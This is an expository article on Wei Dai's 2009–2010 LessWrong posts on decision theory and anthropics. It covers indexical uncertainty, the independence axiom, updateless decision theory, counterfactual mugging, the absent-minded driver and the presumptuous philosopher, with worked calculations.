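# Wei Dai's early LessWrong posts on decision theory and anthropics, 2009 to 2010

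## Up to June 2009: copies, location and the axiom of independence

Wei Dai is a cryptographer and computer engineer who published posts on decision theory and anthropics in 2009 and 2010 on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. Decision theory studies how an agent should choose. Anthropic reasoning draws conclusions from the fact that one exists, or exists as a particular kind of observer. Dai drew on both to ask how an agent should decide when it may have copies, when somebody can predict it, or when it cannot tell where in the world it is. His best-known answer, from August 2009, was later named updateless decision theory (UDT), and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) took it up.

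The standard rule for choosing under uncertainty is to maximise expected utility. The agent assigns each possible outcome of an option a number for how good it is (its utility), multiplies that by the outcome's probability, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. The rule doesn't specify how an act bears on the probabilities. There are two main answers, which usually recommend the same act. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they cause, while evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks them by how good an outcome the agent should expect, given that it chooses the act.

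They differ on Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in 1969 and which is the earliest entry in Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory*. A very good predictor sets two boxes in front of you. A clear box holds $1,000. A closed box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected you to take it alone, and nothing if the predictor expected you to take both. The predictor has already made the prediction when you choose whether to take the closed box alone or both boxes.

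Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Under EDT, taking only the closed box is strong evidence that the million is in it, so that choice is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. EDT therefore recommends taking one box, as it does for any accuracy above 50.05%. Under CDT, the contents of the closed box are already fixed. If q is your probability that the million is there, one box is worth q × $1,000,000 and two boxes are worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever q is. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, describes a version with transparent boxes in which you can see the million. A follower of CDT takes both boxes there too, but the predictor probably foresaw this and left the box empty, so people who choose this way seldom see a million.

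### Which one am I?

In Newcomb's problem you know who and where you are, but after being copied you may not. Suppose a machine duplicates you while you sleep, and two people wake up in identical rooms. You could have a complete description of the world and still not know which of the two people you are. This is called indexical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about where, when or which copy you are, rather than about what the world is like. It matters for choice when an act has different effects in different rooms. It also matters because your copy goes through the same reasoning you do.

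Dai raised the problem on the Extropians mailing list on 20 September 1997, according to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*. In his post, "copying related probability question", an experimenter puts a volunteer to sleep and tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the experimenter duplicates the volunteer and wakes both people in identical rooms. If it lands tails, the experimenter makes no copy. Dai asks for the probability that you are a clone, the probability of heads, and the probability of heads once you learn that you are not a clone.

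Eliezer Yudkowsky (1997), who later started LessWrong, answered 1/4, 1/2 and 1/3. He reasoned that you learn nothing new about the coin by waking up, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2, and the probability that you are the clone is half of that. Dai preferred 1/3, 2/3 and 1/2. His analysis (1997) began with the last question. He argued that once you know you are the original, the duplicate is only matter that the experimenter rearranged out of your sight, no more relevant to the coin than a glass of water that the experimenter boils on heads. So P(heads | original) = 1/2. Given heads, you are equally likely to be either person, so P(original | heads) = 1/2. Together these give P(original) = P(heads). Clones exist only on heads, so P(clone) = ½ P(heads). P(original) and P(clone) must add up to one, so P(heads) = 2/3.

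Dai admitted that neither set of answers is comfortable. Under his, the volunteer's probability moves from 1/2 to 2/3 merely because he goes to sleep and wakes up. Under Yudkowsky's, a volunteer who wakes up and can tell that he is the original has to put heads at 1/3, though he put it at 1/2 the night before.

Counting cases or taking bets doesn't obviously settle the question. Dai rejected long-run frequencies even though they seemed to favour him. He argued that if the experimenter killed each clone afterwards, the frequencies over repeated runs would change radically, but the probabilities should not. Hal Finney, another member of the list, noted that cloning makes a bet non-zero-sum. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) replied that clones may or may not value money that goes to other clones. So you cannot infer the probabilities from the bets until you know what the copies want for each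 other, and then the question is about decisions.

In January 1998 Dai founded the everything-list, a mailing list for discussing the idea that all possible universes exist. If they all do, the meaning of "the effect of my choice" becomes unclear. Normally it means the events that would not have happened had you chosen otherwise. In a message that Bostrom (1998) quotes, Dai objected that if everything exists, there is no alternative totality in which you chose otherwise. Bostrom asked why there couldn't be one. In January 1999 Dai proposed that you should reason as if your present moment of experience had been drawn at random from all such moments, with more weight on those that a short computer program can pick out. This proposal later became known as UDASSA.

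Dai later turned against UD+ASSA. In *against UD+ASSA, part 2* (2007), he pointed out that program length can be measured with infinitely many universal Turing machines, and that nobody could say what would make one of them the right one. In the discussion of *against UD+ASSA, part 1* (2007), Finney wondered whether people would ignore the subjective probability of being in the larger group anyway, and choose by the outcomes they care about.

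By then Dai had described a sharper version of the problem. In a message of June 2002, he imagined two copies of one person, A and B, who each choose between two options without knowing which copy they are. Option 1 gives a good TV if A picks it and a stereo if B does. Option 2 gives a worse TV if A picks it and the good TV if B does. The person prefers the good TV to the worse TV and the worse TV to the stereo, but would rather have a TV and a stereo than two TVs. If each copy values the prizes separately and averages over being A and being B, option 2 scores higher, so both choose it and the person ends up with two TVs. Dai wrote that he "forgot to apply game theory", since if each copy expects the other to pick option 1, neither gains by switching.

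He considered and rejected a simpler fix, which was to think of yourself as both copies at once. In 2002 he objected that it would lead both players to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma where they have forgotten which player they are.

The nearest thing to UDT before 2009 is Dai's 2006 message *proper behavior for a mathematical substructure*. An ideal decision maker would identify the mathematical structure that is itself, find the larger structures that contain it, decide which of those it cares about, deduce what each option would lead to in each of them, and take the option whose combined consequences it likes best. No step uses the probability of being in a particular place. One reader, Brent Meeker, complained that this agent seems to stand outside the mathematics while also being part of it. Dai answered that the agent can't skip the deliberation and deduce its own decision. If a method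 for doing that existed, one could build an AI that applied the method to itself and then did the opposite of what it deduced. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Dai later called this message "a 2006 proto-UDT".

In 2012 Dai published a *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* with ten entries. The first is Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle in which an experimenter wakes a subject once or twice depending on a coin toss, wipes the subject's memory in between, and asks for the probability of heads. The second is indexical uncertainty in general. Later entries include how to choose when all possible worlds exist, uncertainty about mathematical facts, and what decisions are. Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma, the usual main examples in this literature, come last. When a commenter argued that a robot's designer can treat a copy as one more motor on the same controller and ignore the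 philosophy, Dai replied that his interest was "mostly philosophical to begin with". He wrote that in 1997 he had no interest in AI and was wondering how humans would handle probabilities once copying minds became possible.

### The axiom and the vaccines

On 7 June 2009 Dai brought the problem to LessWrong in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*. The axiom is one of the four from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility. Under it, for any prospects A, B and C and any probability p above zero, you prefer A to B exactly when you prefer pA + (1−p)C to pB + (1−p)C. Here pB + (1−p)C means "B with probability p, otherwise C".

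When p is the chance that some possible world is the actual one, the axiom looks hard to deny. If the coin lands heads you get A or B, and if it lands tails you get C. Only one of these will happen, so there seems to be no reason for what you would have got on tails to affect what you want on heads. The axiom also lets you score an option in each possible world separately and then average the scores. The usual philosophical defence, as Johan Gustafsson describes it in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, is that anyone who violates the axiom would, in some sequence of choices, have to act against their own preferences.

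Now let p be the chance of being at one of two locations in a single world. Dai argued that because both locations are real, what happens at one can interact with what happens at the other, physically or in your preferences.

The first issue is physical interaction, which a commenter illustrated with an example that uses memory loss in place of copying. You enter a room and press X or Y, lose your memory, and do it again. Each press of X pays $100 with probability p. Each press of Y pays $150 with probability p, but Y can pay only once. You can't tell the visits apart, so you press the same button both times. The expected value is then 200p dollars for X and 150(2p − p²) dollars for Y. Y is better when p is below 2/3, and X is better when p is above it. At p = 1/2, for example, X is worth $100 and Y $112.50, while at p = 1, X is worth $200 and Y $150. It is a mistake to conclude that Y must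 be better at any odds because $150 is more than $100, since whether Y pays on one visit depends on what happened on the other. The commenter noted that the axiom still works if you use the true odds of getting the $150. But you have to consider both visits together to know those odds.

Dai added his own game to illustrate preferential interaction. Someone copies you while you sleep, and both of you wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A, and button B gives you vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to get a vaccine that works. Suppose exactly one of the two vaccines works, each with probability 1/2, and you and your copy press the same button because you are identical.

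| Button | Original gets | Clone gets | Chance that I am immune | Chance that at least one of us is immune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | vaccine A | vaccine A | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B | vaccine B | vaccine B | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| C | vaccine A | vaccine B | 1/2 | 1 |

C is obviously right, but you can't distinguish it from the other buttons by asking "am I immune?" or by comparing the average number of immune people, which is one for every button. C is better because it guarantees one immune person, and you would rather have that than an even chance of two or none. Somebody who adds up the good across copies has no such preference, so the puzzle doesn't arise for them.

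In the comments, Dai explained the conflict with the axiom. Let p be the probability of being the original. Substituting first vaccine A and then vaccine B for C, the axiom entails that pA + (1−p)A is preferred to pB + (1−p)A exactly when pA + (1−p)B is preferred to pB + (1−p)B. The left side is false because A for both is worse than one of each, 1/2 to 1. The right side is true because one of each is better than B for both, 1 to 1/2. A commenter objected that this assumes you prefer vaccine A to vaccine B, but it doesn't, because the axiom makes each side equivalent to "you prefer A to B", so both must be true or both false, whichever vaccine you prefer.

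The better objection is that Dai described the outcomes wrongly. Utilities should be assigned to outcomes like "we both get vaccine A" rather than "I get vaccine A", and the three buttons then score 1/2, 1/2 and 1 without violating the axiom. Dai's post already accepts this, with the consequence that the probability of being at a location no longer plays a role in the decision. An outcome that covers both rooms is the same whichever room you are in, so if you multiply its utility by p for one room and by 1−p for the other and add the results, p drops out. The mixture pA + (1−p)C is also meaningless when p is the probability of being at a location and A and C are global outcomes, because one world would then have two different total outcomes. Dai wrote that until some extended decision theory gives these probabilities a role, it is not completely clear what people arguing over Sleeping Beauty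 are disagreeing about.

The commenter cousin_it restated the vaccine game as an ordinary coordination game and asked what was interesting about it. Dai agreed that the paradox vanishes in game theory and said his point was that the solution never uses the probability of being in a given room. Another reader wanted to treat "I am the original" and "I am the clone" as separate world states and average over them as usual. That works when the rooms don't interact. In the vaccine game, however, the value of pressing A as the original depends on what the clone presses, and the clone makes the same choice as the original, so the calculation for each room has to include the other.

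### Whole strategies

Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong writer, thought Dai had not gone far enough. He replied that independence fails for every kind of uncertainty, because agents in different possible worlds can trade. Suppose the world forks with equal chances, and the agent in each branch can produce either an amount U1 of what it values itself or a larger amount U2 of what the other agent values. Judged from before the fork, each agent expects U1/2 if both serve themselves and U2/2 if both serve each other. A sceptic answered that this is a Prisoner's Dilemma between worlds, and that showing both agents would gain from cooperating does not make them cooperate. The objection is fair, and Nesov conceded that his theory was still a work in progress.

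Dai asked Nesov what kind of decision theory could cope. "Whole strategies need to be considered instead of individual actions," Nesov wrote, "so that there is only one global decision". A strategy must then prescribe the same action in any two situations the agent can't tell apart. In the vaccine game, two people with three buttons each have nine joint plans, but because their rooms are indistinguishable, only the three in which both press the same button are available. You take the best of those without having to work out how likely you are to be the clone. Dai asked whether probabilities had any role left in Nesov's theory, a question he kept returning to for the rest of the year.

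Dai has since taken back part of the argument. In 2024 a new reader asked how preferring button C could violate Independence, since "one of each" is not a mixture of "both A" and "both B". Dai answered that in 2009 he had been "uncritically assuming CDT". An agent that considers only what its own press causes sees C as a 50% chance of A and a 50% chance of B for itself, so it would violate Independence by strictly preferring C to both A and B. Under EDT, pressing C is evidence that the copy also presses C, and the preference no longer violates the axiom. Dai now thinks the vaccine example is more an argument against CDT than against Independence. He was inclined to keep the part about physical interaction, though he put a question mark after it.

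Even that may be too critical of CDT. The reader suggested that a causal agent could favour C too, since the other person might also press it. If you think your copy is equally likely to press each of the three buttons, independently of you, then pressing A or B gives a 1/2 chance that the two of you get different vaccines, while pressing C gives 2/3. Pressing C therefore raises the chance that at least one of you is immune from 3/4 to 5/6. A causal agent that cares about both people presses C as well, and it goes wrong only if it considers just its own immunity. Dai said he found the CDT case confusing and did not pursue it.

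In March 2026, Ihor Kendiukhov urged dropping the axiom altogether in *On The Independence Axiom*. The standard argument against violating it is that violators can be exploited, because they will pay to adopt a plan before a coin toss and pay again to abandon it afterwards. Kendiukhov replied that an agent who plans for the whole tree of possibilities and sticks to the plan never makes the second payment. Elliott Thornley objected that such an agent must either act against its preferences when the time comes or change them, and that changing them does not defend the original preferences.

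Another commenter doubted that UDT violates Independence. Its individual actions may look like violations, but its choice among whole policies can still maximise an ordinary expected utility. Kendiukhov granted that there may always be some "meta" level where the axiom holds, but asked whether that is useful in practice. Dai faced the same dilemma in 2009. You can save the axiom by enlarging the outcomes, and the policy-level version looks right for the vaccine game, but it does not restore the probability of being in a particular room.

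Dai said in that discussion that UDT came partly from asking what decision theory looks like without Independence. He wrote the theory up two months after the June post, with Nesov's comments in mind. That version still maximised expected utility over mathematical uncertainty, an approach he had called a temporary placeholder. As far as he knows, nobody has replaced it.

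## August and September 2009: updateless decision theory and the absent-minded driver

On 13 August 2009 Dai published *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Yudkowsky had been referring on LessWrong to his unpublished "timeless decision theory" (TDT), and one commenter complained that people discussed it as though they knew what it was. Dai saw little hope that TDT would appear soon, so he built a theory from ideas on the forum and a few of his own. He later called this version UDT1.

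Dai asks you to imagine that you are an AI's decision algorithm. You have your source code, S, and an input, X, which is a string of bits containing all your memories and sensor data. You must return an output, Y, which is your decision. Dai is asking what S should be, so "run S" doesn't answer the question of what to return.

### From outputs to worlds

Suppose S returns Y on input X instead of Z. Any program that calls S with X then receives Y, and if you know the program, you can trace how the rest of its run changes. Dai calls these changes the computational consequences of Y. Logical consequences are broader. A program may call different code, S′, that always returns the same output as S. Choosing Y then also determines what S′ returns, although no signal passes between the two. The link can also be partial, as when the other code returns only the first bit of S's output.

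Dai extends this to the physical world by treating the universe as a program that runs S somewhere inside it. Since you don't know which program that is, S contains a list of world programs P1, P2, P3 and so on. An execution history is the full record of one program's run, and E is a vector of these histories, one for each program. The utility function U assigns a value to the whole vector. If your preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in the others, you can replace U with a probability for each program and a utility for each run.

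For every possible output Y, a subroutine that Dai calls the "mathematical intuition" gives P_Y(E), the probability that the programs run as E describes if S returns Y on input X. S then outputs the Y that maximises the sum, over all E, of P_Y(E) × U(E). One reader asked how the choice of Y could affect this sum when both functions take only E as their argument. It does so because each Y has its own probability distribution over histories, marked by the subscript in P_Y, while the utilities stay fixed.

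This procedure doesn't update on X. If a program never calls S with X and doesn't depend logically on what S returns for X, it runs the same way whatever you choose. When utilities add up across programs, that program therefore contributes the same amount to every option. A Bayesian agent would set its probability to zero and scale up the others, which leaves the ranking of the options unchanged. The two methods can disagree when a program never calls S with X but still depends on what S would return for X.

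The same procedure covers the vaccine game from June, where one program calls S twice with the same input. It also gives ordinary Bayesian predictions where those are right. In Dai's example, an urn holds five red and five white balls, and the S that scores best at predicting each draw outputs the proportion of the remaining balls that are red.

Dai named two major open problems. One is logical uncertainty, because the mathematical intuition is a placeholder for a method that nobody had. The other is how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. He wanted the theory to work even in a multiverse of all mathematical structures, where both problems are hardest. He told Yudkowsky that the proposal had "huge gaps".

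A commenter proposed a version without the mathematical intuition. The world program marks each place where it consults a prediction of your output, and you try each possible choice in those places and pick the one with the best result. This leads to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. He thought something like this was necessary because no algorithm can reliably recognise predictions of itself in arbitrary code. Dai replied that an AI has to reason about other programs anyway, using methods that are sometimes wrong. If a human marks the predictions in advance, the human may have already solved most of the problem.

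### Paying after the coin has landed

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009), posted in March, describes the case that separates UDT1 from theories that update. Omega, a perfectly honest being who can predict your choices, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. You didn't know about any of this before the toss, and you will never meet Omega again. To rule out answers that rely on quantum branching, Nesov also stipulated that the coin lands the same way in nearly all branches of the universe.

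Judged from before the toss, a disposition to pay is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and a disposition to refuse is worth nothing. Dai's program for the case swaps the two sides of the coin, so that Omega asks for money on heads, and starts the agent with $100. On heads the program calls S and deducts $100 if S pays. On tails it calls Omega's prediction of what S would return on heads, and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "pay". With a reliable predictor the balances are:

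| What S returns on heads | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Expected balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

An agent that updates on seeing heads ignores the tails column and compares losing $0 with losing $100. UDT1 still counts that column, because what happens after tails depends on what S returns on heads. Omega doesn't have to be a very good predictor for paying to be the better choice. If paying raises the chance that Omega predicts payment by an amount d, paying gains 0.5 × $10,000 × d on average and costs 0.5 × $100, so it is better whenever d is above one percentage point. According to LessWrong's wiki page *Counterfactual mugging*, both CDT and EDT refuse to pay.

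Many readers would have kept the money. One objected that once the coin has landed against you, the 50% chance of $10,000 is gone, and since Omega won't repeat the offer, you gain nothing by handing over $100. A defender of paying asked readers to picture the other outcome, in which Omega apologises and explains that you would have received $10,000 if its simulation of you had paid. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays, and you can't be that sort of person without paying when asked. This is a good reason to want that disposition beforehand, but not obviously a reason to pay now. A sceptic can accept the argument and still keep the $100, much as a follower of CDT in Newcomb's problem regrets the empty box and still takes both boxes.

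A later variant is harder for the sceptic. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and then gives you $10,000 if you would have paid had it landed the other way. An agent who pays ends up $9,900 ahead every time, while one who gives no weight to the outcome that didn't happen gets nothing. Someone can still care only about what actually happens, and another commenter defended this as a consistent set of values, but it means giving up $9,900 every time.

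Updateless reasoning also has to account for other beings you might have met. A commenter invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused to pay Omega. If p is the chance of meeting No-mega and 1−p the chance of meeting Omega, the expected value of paying is (1−p) × $4,950 and that of refusing is p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. Some readers replied that No-mega is no longer a serious possibility once you have met Omega. But an updateless agent can't use that answer, because the quality of its decision depends on the probabilities it had before it met anyone.

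### Timeless and updateless

Dai had spent days polishing the post because he expected to have to defend it fiercely, but Yudkowsky congratulated him. Yudkowsky wrote that timeless decision theory (TDT) had the same key insight, which was to treat the consequences of a decision as the consequences of a computation having a certain output. He had withheld it to use in a possible PhD thesis and as a test for would-be AI researchers.

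TDT lacked the other half of the theory, because a TDT agent updates on what it sees. Once it has seen how the coin landed, it no longer gives the other side a probability of one half. Yudkowsky said he still didn't know how to handle the counterfactual mugging, having at first overlooked the passage in Dai's post that deals with it. On reflection, he thought there might be a compelling argument for the updateless answer, since an agent that expects such offers would want to be the kind of agent that pays.

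Dai credited Nesov with solving the problem without updating and claimed only to have understood the idea and put it more clearly. Others had already had similar ideas. One commenter said that he and a colleague had found the same rule about four months before Nesov posted it, but hadn't written it up, partly because it didn't help with logical uncertainty. Gary Drescher pointed to a version of Newcomb's problem in his own book, in which he argued that the agent should leave the $1,000 even though it knows the large box is empty.

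The name "updateless decision theory" (UDT) came out of these discussions. Yudkowsky called Dai's theory "updateless", and for a while "Nesov-Dai decision theory", because both men seemed to think Nesov's idea was the important one. He posted a summary of TDT on 19 August. In the comments, Nesov took up Yudkowsky's suggestion to distinguish TDT from UDT, which chooses a whole strategy, a function from states of knowledge to actions. That definition fits Dai's 2010 correction better than it fits UDT1, whose rule picks one output for one input.

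Nesov called UDT "rather vacuous" because an agent that follows the best overall strategy is consistent by definition, and the definition gives no method for finding that strategy. Yudkowsky defended Dai's version, arguing that it makes the right decision on the spot and doesn't have to fix a strategy once and for all from some privileged moment.

The two theories also differ in how an agent works out the consequences of an option. A TDT agent uses a causal graph, a diagram of what influences what, with an added node for the output of the agent's computation. It evaluates an option by setting that node and following the arrows. A UDT1 agent uses its mathematical intuition instead.

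A problem from Drescher shows why this matters. Suppose action 6 is worth 6 and action 7 is worth 7, and you know that you always maximise utility. If you suppose that you choose action 6, it seems to follow that action 6 is worth at least 7. Dai replied that S isn't programmed to reason that way, since it runs the world program with "return action 6" in place of the call to S. Yudkowsky answered that one needs exact rules about which inferences to allow inside such a supposition, and that causal graphs provide them. He granted that the graphs might be unnecessary for an agent that could run all of reality outside itself as a program. UDT1 as Dai wrote it assumes something close to that.

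Their longest argument was about the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Dai imagined two people who each design an AI to play the game once, without either AI seeing the other's code. He thought each designer should make the AI defect, because the other designer's choice is independent. If TDT can't produce that result without a special exception, he argued, it isn't the final theory. Yudkowsky replied that TDT needs no exception, because a TDT agent cooperates only if its choice to cooperate makes the other side sufficiently more likely to cooperate, given the payoffs. He added that anyone who expects designers in general to defect is already assuming that they think alike, which is the kind of correlation TDT takes into account.

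Dai replied with the example of a stubborn designer who secretly builds an AI that defects and beats everyone else's. He eventually concluded that TDT agents would cooperate if they expected enough of the others to run TDT, and would probably defect against an AI of alien origin. By then the two agreed on most of the theory, but they still disagreed about how similarly strangers reason, which neither had a way to measure.

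Dai also found a weakness in his theory. Suppose two similar agents play the dilemma in turn, and the second sees the first one's move. Under UDT1 the second agent doesn't update on the move, so the correlation between them survives. But if it has enough computing power to simulate the first agent, its mathematical intuition may calculate the move, which removes the uncertainty that the correlation depends on. The second agent then defects, and the first, expecting this, defects too. Calculation can therefore cause the same harm that UDT1 avoids by not updating on observations. Dai added this to his "pile of unsolved problems".

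### The driver who can't tell the exits apart

On 16 September Dai turned to a puzzle devised by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein (1997), who defended it against critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*. A driver reaches intersection X, where he can exit for a payoff of 0 or continue to a second intersection, Y. Exiting at Y pays 4 and continuing past it pays 1. The intersections look the same, and at Y he can't remember whether he has already passed X. LessWrong's *absent minded driver dilemma* groups this puzzle with Newcomb's problem, although it has no predictor and only the driver's bad memory connects the two decisions.

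Let p be the probability that he continues at each intersection. He passes both with probability p² and exits at Y with probability p(1−p), so his expected payoff is p² + 4p(1−p) = 4p − 3p². The maximum is 4/3, at p = 2/3.

Now he is on the road and sees an intersection. If he follows the plan, he reaches X on every trip and Y on two trips out of three, so it seems reasonable to put the probability of being at X at 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. From X, continuing with probability p is worth 4p − 3p² as before. From Y it is worth p + 4(1−p) = 4 − 3p. The average is

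0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²,

which is highest at p = 1/3. He has learned nothing that he didn't expect to learn, yet he now wants to abandon the plan. A driver who always switched to 1/3 would average 1 per trip instead of 4/3.

Switching also changes how often he reaches Y, and therefore the 0.6 probability. The only strategy he never wants to revise by this reasoning is to continue with probability 4/9, which gives an average payoff of about 1.19. Piccione and Rubinstein thought the paradox was strongest when the driver can't randomise at all. In that case he plans to continue every time, for a payoff of 1. But at an intersection he gives himself an even chance of being at Y, so exiting seems to have an expected payoff of 2.

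Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, denied that there was any paradox. On their view the driver controls only what he does at the intersection where he is, though he knows that the same reasoning will apply at the other one. So hold the probability of continuing at the other intersection fixed at q, and let p vary only here. Continuing from X is then worth 4 − 3q, and the probability of being at X is 1/(1+q). His expected payoff changes with p at the rate

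[(4 − 3q) − 3q] / (1+q) = (4 − 6q) / (1+q).

If q is below 2/3 he wants to continue with probability 1, and if it is above 2/3 he wants to exit. At q = 2/3 every p is equally good, so he has no reason to leave the plan. The three economists call such a choice "action-optimal". Rabinowicz, in *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003), reached much the same conclusion by a different analysis, and held that the driver only appears to be in danger of abandoning his plan.

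Aumann and his co-authors had suggested that only a "mysterious psychic process" could let the driver control his action at the other intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein weren't satisfied, and asked what mysterious process convinces him that changing his mind now is no evidence about what he will do in identical circumstances later. They thought one could reasonably analyse the case in several ways.

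UDT1 deals with the driver's problem without having to work out where he is. Dai's world program calls S at X and, if S continues, calls it again at Y, passing a random string each time so that S can randomise. The average payoff over all strings is highest when S returns "exit" for a third of them. Strictly, this means choosing a whole policy, but UDT1's rule handles one input at a time and doesn't settle which third of the strings should lead to an exit. Dai corrected this kind of fault in 2010.

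Dai wondered why the three economists hadn't simply told the driver to remember the plan, or work it out again, and follow it. He suggested that this answer may have been too simple to publish, or that ignoring the probability of being at X may have seemed wrong. They may also have wanted a rule for human beings, who would find this one alien, and not been thinking of an AI that can modify itself. Another possible reason was that Aumann had won a Nobel prize for his work in game theory, and their solution resembles game theory. Finally, they may have been trying to solve one puzzle about inconsistency over time without considering the whole collection of puzzles. A commenter added that decision theorists were used to seeing "rational" agents lose, so one more case wouldn't have made them question the definition of rationality.

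Another reader later called the post condescending. He argued that Aumann and colleagues had never abandoned the plan and had only shown how to reason at the intersection if you insist on reasoning there. Dai answered that he hadn't meant to be snide and had been looking for what might make the forum's approach better, because otherwise the most likely explanation was that "we're all deluded in thinking that we're making progress". He also pointed to a passage in the paper about a driver who made no plan at the start and now has "some hard thinking to do". Dai asked why the thinking would be hard if the economists endorsed recomputing the plan on the road.

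Both were partly right. *The Forgetful Passenger*, a companion paper by Aumann and his co-authors, states that the best plan is also action-optimal, meaning optimal for the driver to follow once he is at an intersection. Dai was therefore wrong to write that they had failed to reach the solution. But action-optimality is a weaker guide than choosing the best plan in advance. Several strategies can be action-optimal when only one of them is the best plan, and if the driver can't randomise, no strategy is action-optimal here, since a driver who always continues would want to exit and one who always exits would want to continue.

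### The case for 0.53

One commenter on Dai's post tried to repair the driver's reasoning on the road. Since the driver does the same thing at both intersections, the probability of being at X should be 1/(1+p) for each p he considers, rather than a fixed 0.6. His expected payoff is then (8p − 6p²)/(1+p), which is highest at about p = 0.53. The commenter then explained why the driver shouldn't maximise this quantity. Both routes with a nonzero payoff go through two intersections, so the formula counts their payoffs twice, although the driver receives only one payoff per trip. The formula is right for someone who takes a separate bet on the payoff at each intersection. A driver who uses 0.53 averages about 1.28 per trip, less than the plan's 1.33.

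Dai thought the real problem was to find a general method that gives the right decisions and also makes sense as an account of what the driver believes, rather than to find the errors in such calculations. UDT gave the right decision, but he found it unsatisfying that it never used the probability of being at X.

In *Rational updating at the crossroads* (2024), Silvia Milano and Andrés Perea defend 0.53. They call the outcomes home (4), a motel (1) and a scary road (0), and divide the trip into two periods. Before setting out, the driver considers six possibilities, one for each destination in each period. When he sees an exit, he can rule out the one in which he is in the second period and already on the scary road. Ordinary Bayesian updating on this information leads to the commenter's formula.

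Their main argument is that a driver who doesn't update this way will accept bets that together guarantee a loss. For example, a driver who continues with probability 2/3 starts with a 2/3 probability of reaching home or the motel. Milano and Perea would have him raise it to 0.8 when he sees an exit, but suppose he keeps it at 2/3. Before he leaves, he would accept a bet that wins $1.90 if he reaches either place and loses $2.20 if he doesn't. At every exit, he would accept another that loses $1 if he reaches either place and wins $2.10 if he doesn't, since each bet is favorable by his own probabilities. If he reaches home or the motel, he has come to two exits, so he wins $1.90 and loses $2, a net loss of ten cents. If he ends up on the scary road, he has come to only one, so he loses $2.20 and wins $2.10, which is also a net loss of ten cents.

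This is a good argument for 0.8 but a much weaker one for 0.53. The second bet pays out at every exit, while the trip pays only once, a difference the commenter had pointed out in 2009. A driver can bet at 0.8 and still continue with probability 2/3. Milano and Perea themselves find it awkward to say what the driver should do if he could commit to a probability before leaving. He would regret committing to 2/3 once on the road, and committing to 0.53 would look like a mistake from the start, so they conclude that neither commitment seems rational.

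## September to December 2009: many observers, Bayesian updating and what probabilities are

Three weeks after the August post, Dai returned to the kind of puzzle that had led him to UDT. *Torture vs. Dust vs. the Presumptuous Philosopher* (3 September 2009) discusses a thought experiment of Bostrom's that Dai had already written about on the everything-list in 2002, according to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*.

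In a thought experiment set in 2100, physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates, T1 and T2, which the evidence supports about equally. The universe contains a trillion trillion observers if T1 is true, and a trillion times as many if T2 is true. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment that will rule out one of the theories when a philosopher tells them not to bother. The philosopher argues that because T2 implies so many more observers, our own existence makes it about a trillion times more likely than T1.

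This follows from the self-indication assumption (SIA), under which you should reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers who might exist. Bostrom meant the case as an objection to SIA. Under the main alternative, the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you keep the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds and treat yourself as a random pick from the observers in whichever world is actual, which leaves T1 and T2 at even odds.

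Before he settled on UDT, Dai considered avoiding both rules by discarding only the hypotheses under which you wouldn't exist, but he rejected the idea. He pointed out that T1 and T2 are each a class of hypotheses, because a physical theory predicts nothing without initial conditions. A larger finite universe has more chances to contain somebody with exactly your memories, so discarding the universes without such a person favours T2 again.

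### Counting people instead of changing the odds

A UDT1 agent doesn't update on the fact that it exists, so T1 and T2 keep their prior probabilities of 1/2 each. The number of observers matters only because T2's world programs call the agent's algorithm about a trillion times as often, so each decision affects a trillion times as many people.

In Dai's version, the experiment costs one dollar. If the physicists skip it and assume T2 when T1 is true, they eventually build a power plant that blows up and kills someone. Let the small world have N observers, the experiment cost c per observer, and wrongly ruling out the small world do harm D per observer.

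| | Run the experiment | Skip it and assume T2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss if T1 is true | Nc | ND |
| Total loss if T2 is true | 10¹²Nc | 0 |
| Expected total loss | ½(10¹² + 1)Nc | ½ND |
| Expected average loss per observer | c | ½D |

An agent who sums everyone's welfare skips the experiment whenever D is less than (10¹² + 1)c, while one who averages it skips only when D is less than 2c. The summing agent therefore runs the experiment only if a death is worse than a trillion people losing a dollar each. Dai compared this with Yudkowsky's "Torture vs. Dust Specks", which asks whether torturing one person could be better than letting an enormous number of people each get a dust speck in the eye.

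You reach the same thresholds if you count only your own cost and harm and weight them by anthropic probabilities. The chance of T1 is 1/(10¹² + 1) under SIA, which gives the summing agent's threshold, and 1/2 under SSA, which gives the averaging agent's. But if you use SIA and also sum over everyone the decision affects, you double-count the people and would skip the experiment for any D up to (10²⁴ + 1)c.

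One commenter thought the deaths and dollars were a distraction, and proposed that each person choose between getting one dust speck if the world is large and getting a hundred if it is small. The two agents disagree even in this version, where nobody dies, since the summing agent accepts the hundred specks and the averaging agent accepts the one.
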